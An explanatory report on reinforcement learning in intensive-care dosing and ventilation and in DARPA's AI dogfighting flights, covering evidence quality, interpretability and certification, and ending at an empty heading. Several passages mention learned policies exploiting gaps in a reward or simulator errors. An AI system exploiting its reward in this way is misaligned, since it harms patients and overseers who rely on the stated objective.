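# Reinforcement learning in national security, healthcare and law: the demand for interpretable models and the problem of certification

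## What is reinforcement learning, and when is its use safety-critical?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to make sequences of decisions from a numerical score, called the reward, that it receives after each decision. It learns which choices lead to a higher total reward from many attempts of its own, or from records of other people's attempts, without being told which decision was correct. The method became famous through games such as Go, and researchers have since proposed or tested it for dosing drugs in intensive care, flying combat aircraft, defending computer networks and choosing whom a tax authority should audit. A bad decision in these fields can harm someone's health or finances, or kill them. The people who would adopt such a system therefore tend to ask whether anyone can understand why it acts as it does, and whether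 some authority can certify it.

### A dose every four hours

Picture a patient in intensive care whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low. A vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, can raise it, but too much of the drug starves the gut and the fingers of blood. Every four hours a program reads the patient's chart and sets the dose for the next four. (The best-known medical RL systems, which learn doses for sepsis, have roughly this shape.)

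The *state* is the information the program reads. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the medical literature, lists its typical contents: age, weight, heart rate, blood pressure, blood tests such as lactate, and fluid intake and output. The *action* is the dose. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, often a small amount at each step if a severity score improves and a large amount at the end if the patient survives. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. It might be a lookup table, a flow chart that a nurse could follow, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

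The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution $d_0$ of starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there.

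Patients often violate that assumption. Two people with identical charts at noon may differ because one has been on the drug for three days and has stopped responding to it. Unless the chart includes that history, the program cannot tell them apart. A more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, treats the chart as a set of clues to a hidden true state. Perera and colleagues note, however, that most healthcare work assumes the simpler model.

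The aim of RL is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H \,\big]$$

The formula discounts the reward $r_t$ at each four-hour step $t$ by a factor of $\gamma^t$ and adds up the results over the whole stay, which ends at step $H$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means that this total is then averaged over all the courses $\tau$ that the illness might take under that policy.

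The discount factor looks like a technicality, and it isn't one. It has two jobs, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains: it keeps the sum finite when the task has no fixed end, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a discount factor of $1 - 1/T$ amounts to looking about $T$ steps ahead. At four hours a step, 0.99 therefore means a horizon of nearly 17 days, while 0.9 means 40 hours. Under the lower setting a reward for survival on day five, 30 steps away, would count for about 4% of its face value. (Where the length of the task is known in advance, the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and avoid the problem.)

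Most algorithms do not search over whole policies directly. They estimate *values*. The value of a state is the discounted total that a policy can expect to collect from there onward, and the value of an action in a state, usually written $Q$, is the same total if the program takes that action first. For the best possible policy these values satisfy a recursion:

$$Q^{\star}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a_{t+1}} Q^{\star}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

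An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose a high dose brings the patient's blood pressure into range at once, for a reward of 1, but strains the kidneys and leaves the patient in a state worth 2. A moderate dose gives no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the high dose is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 and the moderate dose 4.5, so the moderate dose is better. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the values are 1.4 and 1.0, so the high dose is better. Clinicians know this conflict well. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* and point out that a treatment with no immediate benefit may serve the patient better later, and that short-term and long-term reward can directly contradict each other.

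Someone also has to specify the reward, and much can go wrong at this step, before any learning starts. Survival matters most, but it is observed only once per patient, which gives the algorithm little to learn from. Length of stay is easy to measure, but rewarding short stays also rewards sending people home too early. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a policy can exploit whatever the reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal. In this literature, "optimal" means optimal for the stated reward, so an optimal policy may not be good for the patient.

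The *bandit* is a simpler version of the full problem, in which each choice earns a reward but does not affect the next situation. Murphy gives the example of a clinical trial, where the doctor picks a treatment for each patient and the choice does not affect which patient arrives next. Dosing one patient repeatedly is not a bandit problem, because the noon dose affects the patient's condition at four o'clock.

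### Prediction and decision

Much of the AI that hospitals already use is predictive. A risk score might put a patient's chance of dying at 30%, which is useful, but a doctor cannot tell from that figure alone whether to raise the dose. One patient with that score may need more of the drug, while another may be ill partly because of it. Perera and colleagues describe this as a gap between what will happen and what should be done. Zhao observes that a model with better predictive fit does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

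There is a further difference, and the mathematics makes it visible. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a particular course of illness is

$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The factor $T$ depends on the patient's body, while $\pi$ is set by the program. Because the distribution of the data depends on $\pi$, a new policy changes which states occur. A program that prefers more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors did will, by evening, be treating patients on high doses and little fluid, and the hospital's past records may contain very few such patients. A policy therefore has to stay accurate on the states that its own actions bring about. Zhao calls this a harder question than whether a predictive model stays accurate on a new population.

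The distinction between prediction and reinforcement learning is not absolute, because doctors who act on a risk score also change what happens next, and so change the data. But a person chooses the action, and the score's designers did not have to work out where a long series of such actions would lead.

### Trial, simulation and records

In textbook RL, the system learns by acting, observing the result, adjusting the policy and acting again. It must explore, sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet estimate well, because otherwise it would never discover that an unfamiliar dose works better. Trying such an action on a patient in shock risks the patient's life. In 2020, Levine and colleagues named this need for live interaction as one of the biggest obstacles to wider use of RL, and the obstacle remains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical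 trials and autonomous systems among the applications where live data are expensive, slow or high-stakes to collect. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of prescriptions for a bowel disease, states that randomised exploration is rarely ethical in patient care.

There are rare exceptions where errors do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) cites an algorithm that Anna Trella and colleagues deployed in an oral health trial, where it learned online from the participants. Phone-based programs that encourage physical activity have used similar methods. A badly timed prompt does almost no harm, and the system can try another one the next day.

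Armed forces face a similar obstacle. An aircraft that learned by trial and error in flight would crash before it became competent, and the opponent whose behaviour matters most is not available for practice. In a simulator, a program can lose thousands of engagements without harm before anyone installs it in a real machine. For this to work, the simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the conditions the system will meet, and supply inputs that match those of the deployed hardware, according to Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Engineers call any remaining mismatch the simulation–reality gap.

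Simulation works better for aircraft than for patients, because the equations of flight are good and nobody has comparable equations for a person with sepsis. Hospitals do have records, so most medical RL is *offline RL*, which learns a policy from recorded decisions without trying new ones. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from "off-policy" learning, in which an algorithm reuses old experience but also keeps collecting more. In offline RL, the doctors' past decisions form a fixed dataset, and the policy is not used on patients until training is over. Researchers can also combine simulation with records, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes, by fitting a model of the patient to the records and training the policy on that model. Anything missing from the records will then be missing from the model too.

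The dose entered in a patient's record may be the one the doctor ordered rather than the one the nurse gave. More seriously, the records show outcomes only for doses that doctors chose. An offline algorithm may come to favour a rare dose where it has the least evidence. Having more records does not solve this because, as Zhao notes, millions of them can contain almost nothing about a rare action in a rare state. This is an instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

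### When an error is safety-critical

A use of RL is safety-critical when an error can do serious harm, and more so the harder that harm is to undo. The same algorithm might schedule phone reminders or run an infusion pump, so the classification depends on the use as well as the software. Zhao argues that the evidence required before use should rise with the immediacy and irreversibility of the action. A system that sends low-risk messages can learn cautiously on live users, while one that controls a drug or a device may need prior evidence and close oversight. Decisions that allocate something across a population are harder to classify, because each may be reversible for the individual while errors accumulate on the same groups over years. Unjustified tax audits are partly like this. A weapon striking the wrong target is the extreme case of immediate and irreversible harm. Four hours of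 the wrong dose is an intermediate case, since the error can often, but not always, be corrected at the next step.

In RL, a sequence of actions can also cause harm that no single step would cause. The running example in Imrie and colleagues is a delivery vehicle that must not spend more than about 20 time steps inside hazardous zones. No single step inside a zone breaks the rule. The dosing program could fail in the same way if every dose were within the permitted range but the total damaged the kidneys. Safety engineers therefore have to examine whole runs of behaviour, and there are far more of these than individual state–action pairs.

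Who carries out the action also matters. The dosing policy could suggest a dose to a doctor or control the pump itself. If it advises a doctor, the doctor and the program together form the policy that treats the patient, because the doctor may accept, modify, delay or ignore the advice. The doctor may also come to trust the advice too much or tire of the alerts.

How much safer it is for a model to advise a doctor than to act on its own depends on whether the doctor can check the advice. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept that people probably do not need to understand a model when the stakes are low, or when they can verify or modify its output afterwards. Their example of the latter is software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, since a radiologist can see whether the outline fits. A dose is harder to check, because nothing in the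 number shows whether it is right, and its effects appear hours later, mixed up with those of everything else that happened to the patient. Rudin and colleagues argue that in medicine an unreadable model turns a computer-aided decision into an automated one, because the physician cannot follow the reasoning. That is a little strong, since a doctor will still reject a dose that looks absurd, but it does describe the dangerous case, in which the dose looks plausible and is wrong. Four hours at least give a doctor time to think, whereas a fight in the air or an attack on a network may leave only seconds, too little time for a human to review each action.

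### Readable, explained, robust

People who want assurance about such a system often ask for several different things at once. An *interpretable policy* is one that a person can read and follow directly. Rudin and colleagues define interpretable models in general as those whose form the designer has restricted to make them easier for people to understand, and they say the right restrictions vary by field. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account, added afterwards, of a policy that people cannot read directly. *Robustness* means continuing to behave acceptably when conditions differ from training or when an opponent interferes.

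A policy can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the dosing program is a three-line rule: if mean blood pressure is below 65, raise the dose one step; if it is above 75, lower it one step; otherwise, leave it alone. Any nurse can read the rule, and it needs no added explanation. But it is fragile, because if the pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the rule will raise the dose every four hours in a patient whose pressure is fine.

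Suppose a neural network replaces the rule, and added software lists the three chart entries with the most influence on each dose. The doctor now has an explanation, but nobody can read the network. The same stuck sensor may lead to equally bad doses, while low blood pressure appears on the list as a plausible reason for them. Zhao warns that the plausibility of a post-hoc explanation is no evidence that it is faithful to what the model does. Another network could be trained on charts from many hospitals, with deliberately corrupted readings, until its doses stay reasonable when a sensor fails. That network is robust, at least to this fault, but it is as opaque as the previous one and provides no explanation.

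Of the three programs, the readable rule has the flaw that is easiest to find, which is a fair part of the case for readability. Readability helps people notice faults but does not remove them. Rudin and colleagues note that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them, rather than creating trust, and users may decide not to.

*Verification* means showing, by proof or by test, that a system meets its stated requirements. *Certification* is formal acceptance by an authority, such as a medical device regulator, that people may use the system for a given purpose. Verification supports certification but cannot replace it, because the authority also has to judge whether the requirements were the right ones. For example, anyone can prove from the simple rule's three lines that it never raises the dose by more than one step at a time. That proof would not help the patient with the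 stuck sensor, because nobody wrote a requirement about sensors.

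## What has reinforcement learning done in hospitals?

Researchers have built many RL policies for hospital treatment but have tried very few on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five judged a policy only against past records, two used a simulator, and three went on to a trial in people. Most of the evidence therefore compares what doctors did with what a policy would have done. Patients whose doctors agreed with the policy often fared better, but they weren't randomly assigned to that treatment, so the agreement may not be the cause.

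### The AI Clinician

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the model for later work. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, but nobody is sure of the right balance. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) argued that current doses probably harm some patients, and trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose better ones. The work used 96,000 patient records, according to Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

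The model divides each stay into four-hour steps and sorts every chart into one of 750 clusters of similar patients, which serve as the states. The actions are the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, including giving neither. The reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, and Komorowski and colleagues scaled it so that a treatment's average return can range from −100 to +100. They counted how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each combination of doses, then solved the resulting table by policy iteration. This procedure calculates the value of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

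On average, the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its choices had a higher value than the doctors'. In a second database, drawn from many American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) disputed nearly all of these claims. The original team replied the same year, and the exchange is still worth following because later systems have faced the same objections.

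Some of the criticism was misplaced. Jeter and colleagues described one patient whose blood pressure stayed far below the usual target for more than ten hours, and listed the doses their own version of the model would have given. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this was a different model from their own. Jeter's group had trained it on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it could learn little about when to start a drug. A single unusual case is also weak evidence about a policy for thousands of people.

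Jeter and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. They applied the method that had favoured the AI Clinician to a policy of never giving either drug, and in most runs that policy scored higher than the doctors. The method is a form of *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from records made under other policies. It relies on the stays in which doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, for a policy of giving neither drug, those are the stays of the healthiest patients, so its high score is meaningless. They added that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited in the same way, because it prescribes more vasopressor than the doctors did.

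That reply is correct about the zero-drug policy but only partly reassuring about the AI Clinician. The two policies are different, but their scores come from the same method, which ranked withholding treatment from people with sepsis above the care they actually received.

The team's other evidence was of mixed strength. They simulated 2.5 million stays with their table of transitions and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. The match is close, but the simulated patients followed the doctors' policy, so it doesn't test what happens under a new one. The team had also barred actions that doctors hardly ever took. Doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and at most 5% of the time in the other 237.

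The two groups also disagreed about the reward, and Komorowski's side had a strong case. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy to keep blood pressure up in the short term. Komorowski and colleagues answered that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve the readings on the monitor can worsen long-term survival. They partly accepted the criticism of the four-hour time step, calling it "quite coarse". Frost and colleagues have since given reason for concern about time steps of that length. In their simulation of insulin dosing, every policy that learned from four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated its data.

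Hospital records are messy training data. According to the reply, the second database contained more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of a single drug, norepinephrine. The team excluded every hospital whose data they doubted. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients as a medical device, which was much more modest than the title of the university's announcement.

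### When to add a second drug

Patients in septic shock, where blood pressure falls dangerously low, usually get norepinephrine first. If that is not enough, doctors may add vasopressin, another vasopressor, but they differ widely on when. In a more recent sepsis study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides only whether to start vasopressin, every hour for up to 120 hours. Their reward combines both sides of the earlier dispute by counting death in hospital as well as changes in blood pressure, lactate, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose.

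They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started it earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock, compared with 5 for the doctors) and at about half the norepinephrine dose. When a patient's treatment in a given hour matched the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

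The adjustment gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their recorded condition, so that those who got the recommended treatment and those who did not would resemble each other on everything the analysis included. It could not correct for facts the analysis left out. Suppose the policy recommends vasopressin, but a doctor withholds it because the family has asked for no further escalation. That patient counts as a disagreement with the policy and will probably die, for reasons unrelated to vasopressin. The data also lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, both of which matter a great deal in sepsis.

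Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would need to be linked to both agreement with the policy and death by a ratio of about 1.46 to explain the whole result. A factor that strong is plausible in patients this ill. They also tested whether agreement predicted something it could not influence, which was whether a death fell in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. As expected, it did not.

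The result was less stable when the team changed their own design. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the policy's horizon from roughly 100 hours to 20, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included 1. The association was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. None of these choices has an obviously right answer, so if the finding depends on them, a doctor has less reason to trust any one version of the rule.

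*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading AI studies, compares the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, which together give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The comparison is rough, because a relative risk and an odds ratio are different measures and the trials mostly tested whether the drug helps, with less attention to when it should start. Even so, the benefit in the RL study is larger than the trials would suggest. The guide also allows that whether vasopressin saves lives may depend on timing, which would reconcile the two findings.

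In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The researchers call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that they plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

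*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin, in which whole hospitals follow one of two strategies and later swap. One strategy is to start vasopressin once the other vasopressors reach a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute; the other is to wait for 0.4. The RL policy's median starting point was 0.20 and the doctors' was 0.37, so the trial bears directly on whether starting earlier is better, but it does not test the policy itself. If the lower threshold saved lives, hospitals could adopt it as a simple rule in their protocols, without needing a learned policy.

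### Ventilators

Research on ventilator settings has followed the same pattern. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, a system trained on 11,943 episodes of mechanical ventilation. VentAI chose small breaths, of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, about three times as often as doctors did. Its estimated return was 83.3, against 51.1 for the doctors. Returns are measured in units of a reward that the designers defined, so the 32-point lead has no direct clinical meaning. The lead was also estimated entirely from records.

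VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published on 1 October 2026, recommends ventilator settings using offline RL and also takes account of intensivists' preferences. The study covered 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for a test at Seoul National University Hospital, and 1,011 for a test on records from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. It reported results in ventilator-free days, a unit that clinicians use. Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

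Those would be large gains if the system had caused them. In Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, explains why nobody can yet say that it did. No patient in the study received treatment guided by VentPilot. Doctors may have chosen settings in response to changes that the data captured poorly, and agreement with the algorithm may be more common in patients who were easier to manage. The second possibility seems quite likely for ventilators. A patient whose lungs are recovering can stay on conventional settings, which a system trained on doctors' decisions will tend to recommend. When a patient is getting worse, the doctor has to depart from those settings, and the patient will also spend longer on the ventilator.

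Bihorac also notes that the larger gain comes from the smaller group of patients. The Mayo Clinic figure of 3.1 days is the better guide because it comes from more people and from outside the hospital where the team did its internal testing. Lee and colleagues call for further clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

### Insulin

Insulin dosing is an easier problem for RL than sepsis treatment. Glucose responds to a dose within hours, staff measure it often, and most doctors agree on the target range. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an hourly insulin dose for the first day after heart surgery. It is "distributional", meaning it learns the whole spread of returns that might follow a dose as well as the average. This matters because a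 dose with good average results can still cause dangerously low glucose in a few patients.

Desman and colleagues trained GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients and tested it on 920 others from the same database and 649 from a separate one. Its estimated return was 0.0 against −1.29 for the doctors in the internal test, and −0.63 against −1.02 in the external test. The internal figure is inflated because they had trained 200 versions and kept the one that looked best on those same 920 patients. On the external patients the lead shrank from 1.29 to 0.39, although the confidence intervals still did not overlap.

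GLUCOSE recommends less insulin than doctors give when blood glucose is below 180 milligrams per decilitre, and more when it is above 200. The widest disagreements came at around 140, the bottom of the recommended range for critically ill patients, where doctors in the internal test gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. A cautious doctor might well agree with the program here, because more insulin at that level risks pushing glucose too low. The pattern is simple enough that a revised paper protocol might deliver some of the benefit, if the benefit is real.

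Desman and colleagues then asked two senior endocrinologists to review the full records of 20 past patients, including what happened next, and write out the hourly doses they would have wanted. GLUCOSE was given only the current state. Its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units in the internal cases and 1.90 in the external ones, while the treating clinicians' actual doses differed by 1.97 and 2.24. Senior intensivists who reviewed the same cases with hindsight came slightly closer than GLUCOSE, at 0.82 and 1.58, but those differences could be due to chance.

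In a final round, two other intensivists rated all the dosing plans without knowing their source. They rated GLUCOSE's plans as good as or better than the human plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. This is decent evidence that experts would find the doses reasonable, but it measures only agreement with experts, since no patients received GLUCOSE's doses.

Insulin researchers also have the advantage of UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes built at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova in Italy. Frost and colleagues ran their timing experiment on it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery, but good results in it do not clear a policy for use on patients.

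### Trials in people

One of the three systems in the Frost review that reached a human trial doses insulin. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds two connected models from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patient model predicts how a patient's glucose will change over the next day, and the policy model learns which doses to give by trying them on the patient model. The policy model also learns to imitate doctors' prescriptions, which keeps its doses within a reasonable range.

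That second source of learning is a sensible precaution, because the simulated patient's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 millimoles per litre, about a third of the width of the target range (3.9 to 10.0). A policy that exploited these errors might choose doses that work in the simulation but fail in a real patient.

Wang and colleagues first tested the system on 40 past cases, where its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units. The average difference was 1.46 units for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience, and 0.95 for senior physicians. The team then installed the system in a hospital's computer network for a prospective study, and finally ran a feasibility trial in 16 patients, who did not know how their doses were chosen. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre over the trial. No patient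 had an episode of severe low glucose, or of high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

In this trial, unlike the work described above, real patients received the treatment and the team measured their outcomes. But there was no control group. People who enter hospital with high glucose tend to improve anyway, with regular meals, frequent tests and a doctor adjusting their insulin, so the trial cannot show how much the system contributed. The safety evidence is also limited, because zero severe episodes among 16 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one patient in six. Wang and colleagues called their results preliminary and asked for larger studies.

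The other two systems are for non-drug treatments outside intensive care. Gao and colleagues (2023) developed controllers for deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses into the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. The controllers are closed-loop, meaning that the device adjusts itself using measured signals, without a doctor approving each change. Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot feasibility study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. A feasibility study tests whether a treatment is practical and is usually too small to establish whether it works.

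The Frost review covers only offline RL, but other forms of RL have also reached patients. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tested a program that learned which kinds of text message prompted each person with diabetes to take their medicines. The trial randomly assigned people to receive the messages or not, and gave both groups electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. The people who received messages took their medicines more reliably. Because the assignment was random, that difference is much better evidence of an effect than any of the associations from hospital records.

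It is still unclear how much of the effect is due to RL. The control group received no messages, so ordinary reminders might have worked as well, and Lauffenburger and colleagues would like future trials to test what the learning adds. Their trial was also small, and adherence varied more from person to person than they had planned for. They leave it to a larger study to test whether the messages improve long-term health.

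## What has reinforcement learning done in national security?

RL agents have flown real fighter jets against human pilots, whereas most medical policies have been tested only on past patient records. But the flights were tests, with a human pilot aboard and no live weapons. None of the air combat programmes described here has announced that a pilot trained by machine learning is in operational service, and officials have kept the score of the best-known fights secret.

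### Dogfights in a simulator

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. ACE's stated purpose was to increase trust in combat autonomy, and its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots must master basic dogfight manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions such as escort.

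DARPA first wanted to know whether AI agents could learn those manoeuvres. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to build a virtual arena for the agents, according to the laboratory's account, *AlphaDogfight Trials*. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

The runner-up used hierarchical RL. Its designers trained several policies, each specialised for one aspect of a fight, and another to choose among them as the fight developed. This agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

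These scores came from a simulator, and the agents had also trained in one. There was little alternative, because flight data for training are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes. But an agent may also learn the simulator's quirks. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed ACE in 2021, warned that earlier efforts had been "brittle" in the real world because some solutions relied too heavily on artefacts of the simulation (quoted in TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*). For example, an agent trained in a simulator that always reports the opponent's exact position does not learn what to do when it loses sight of the opponent.

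### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, which made it convenient for testing any kind of experimental pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flight tests with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents came from ACE and others from the laboratory's own programme.

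The ACE flights used simulated opponents and weapons and carried a safety pilot to take over if anything went wrong, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Four development teams flew different algorithms. The original plan was to test smaller aircraft first, but the programme went straight to the full-size jet, which saved at least a year.

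In September 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

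The agents were trained partly with RL. ACE's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters that they learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations that rewarded good moves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI, one of the contractors, describes extensive RL training in *Autonomy for the World*, but says it used RL "where appropriate", alongside other techniques. The system was therefore not a single network that learned everything from scratch.

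In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride showed that senior officials had confidence in the arrangement, but it added little technical evidence.

### How the team made the flights acceptable

At the time of the dogfights, no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The team instead arranged the flights so that a bad decision by an agent would be unlikely to result in the loss of the aircraft.

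Shield AI's agents did most of their learning and failing in simulation. The company ran millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league, where the best agents met steadily stronger opponents. An agent then had to pass tests in a detailed simulation and on real aircraft hardware before it could fly. To count as ready, it had to win more than 90% of the fights it started on the offensive and lose its aircraft in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The company also checked how smoothly the agent moved the controls and how accurately it used the gun.

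The engineers also added safety limits to the software before the live flights, because nothing in the early simulations had stopped an agent from overloading the aeroplane's structure and breaking it, Hefron said. As in the dosing example, an agent won't learn to avoid causing damage if the damage doesn't lower its reward. For the exercise as a whole, Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for calling off a fight.

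Since the late 1990s, long before the agents were developed, the X-62A has also carried a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Engineers call this general design runtime assurance. The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves, by means that did not depend on it.

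Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and an ACE safety pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but still rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. That rating rested more on the trips and the pilots than on the agents, so the X-62A's safety record does not simply carry over to a drone with no pilot aboard and different limits.

Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler does not say how often, if ever, the automatic trips activated. Breaking Defense, citing a DARPA video, reports that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

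The last factor was how quickly the team could revise its software. It changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes within a day. It could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and occasionally after take-off. Engineers could therefore fix a fault before the next flight, but that flight then tested a slightly different agent, so evidence from earlier flights applied to it less directly. This trade-off suits research, but it would be awkward for an authority asked to approve a fixed product.

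The Test Pilot School later tested coded limits separately from learned agents. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in September 2024 a system called Guardrails, which corrects commands that would break a safety limit, passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, including deliberate attempts by the pilot to exceed the limits. The tests show that such limits can restrain a determined human pilot in a fast jet, but an RL agent might push against them in other ways.

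### What changed between simulation and flight

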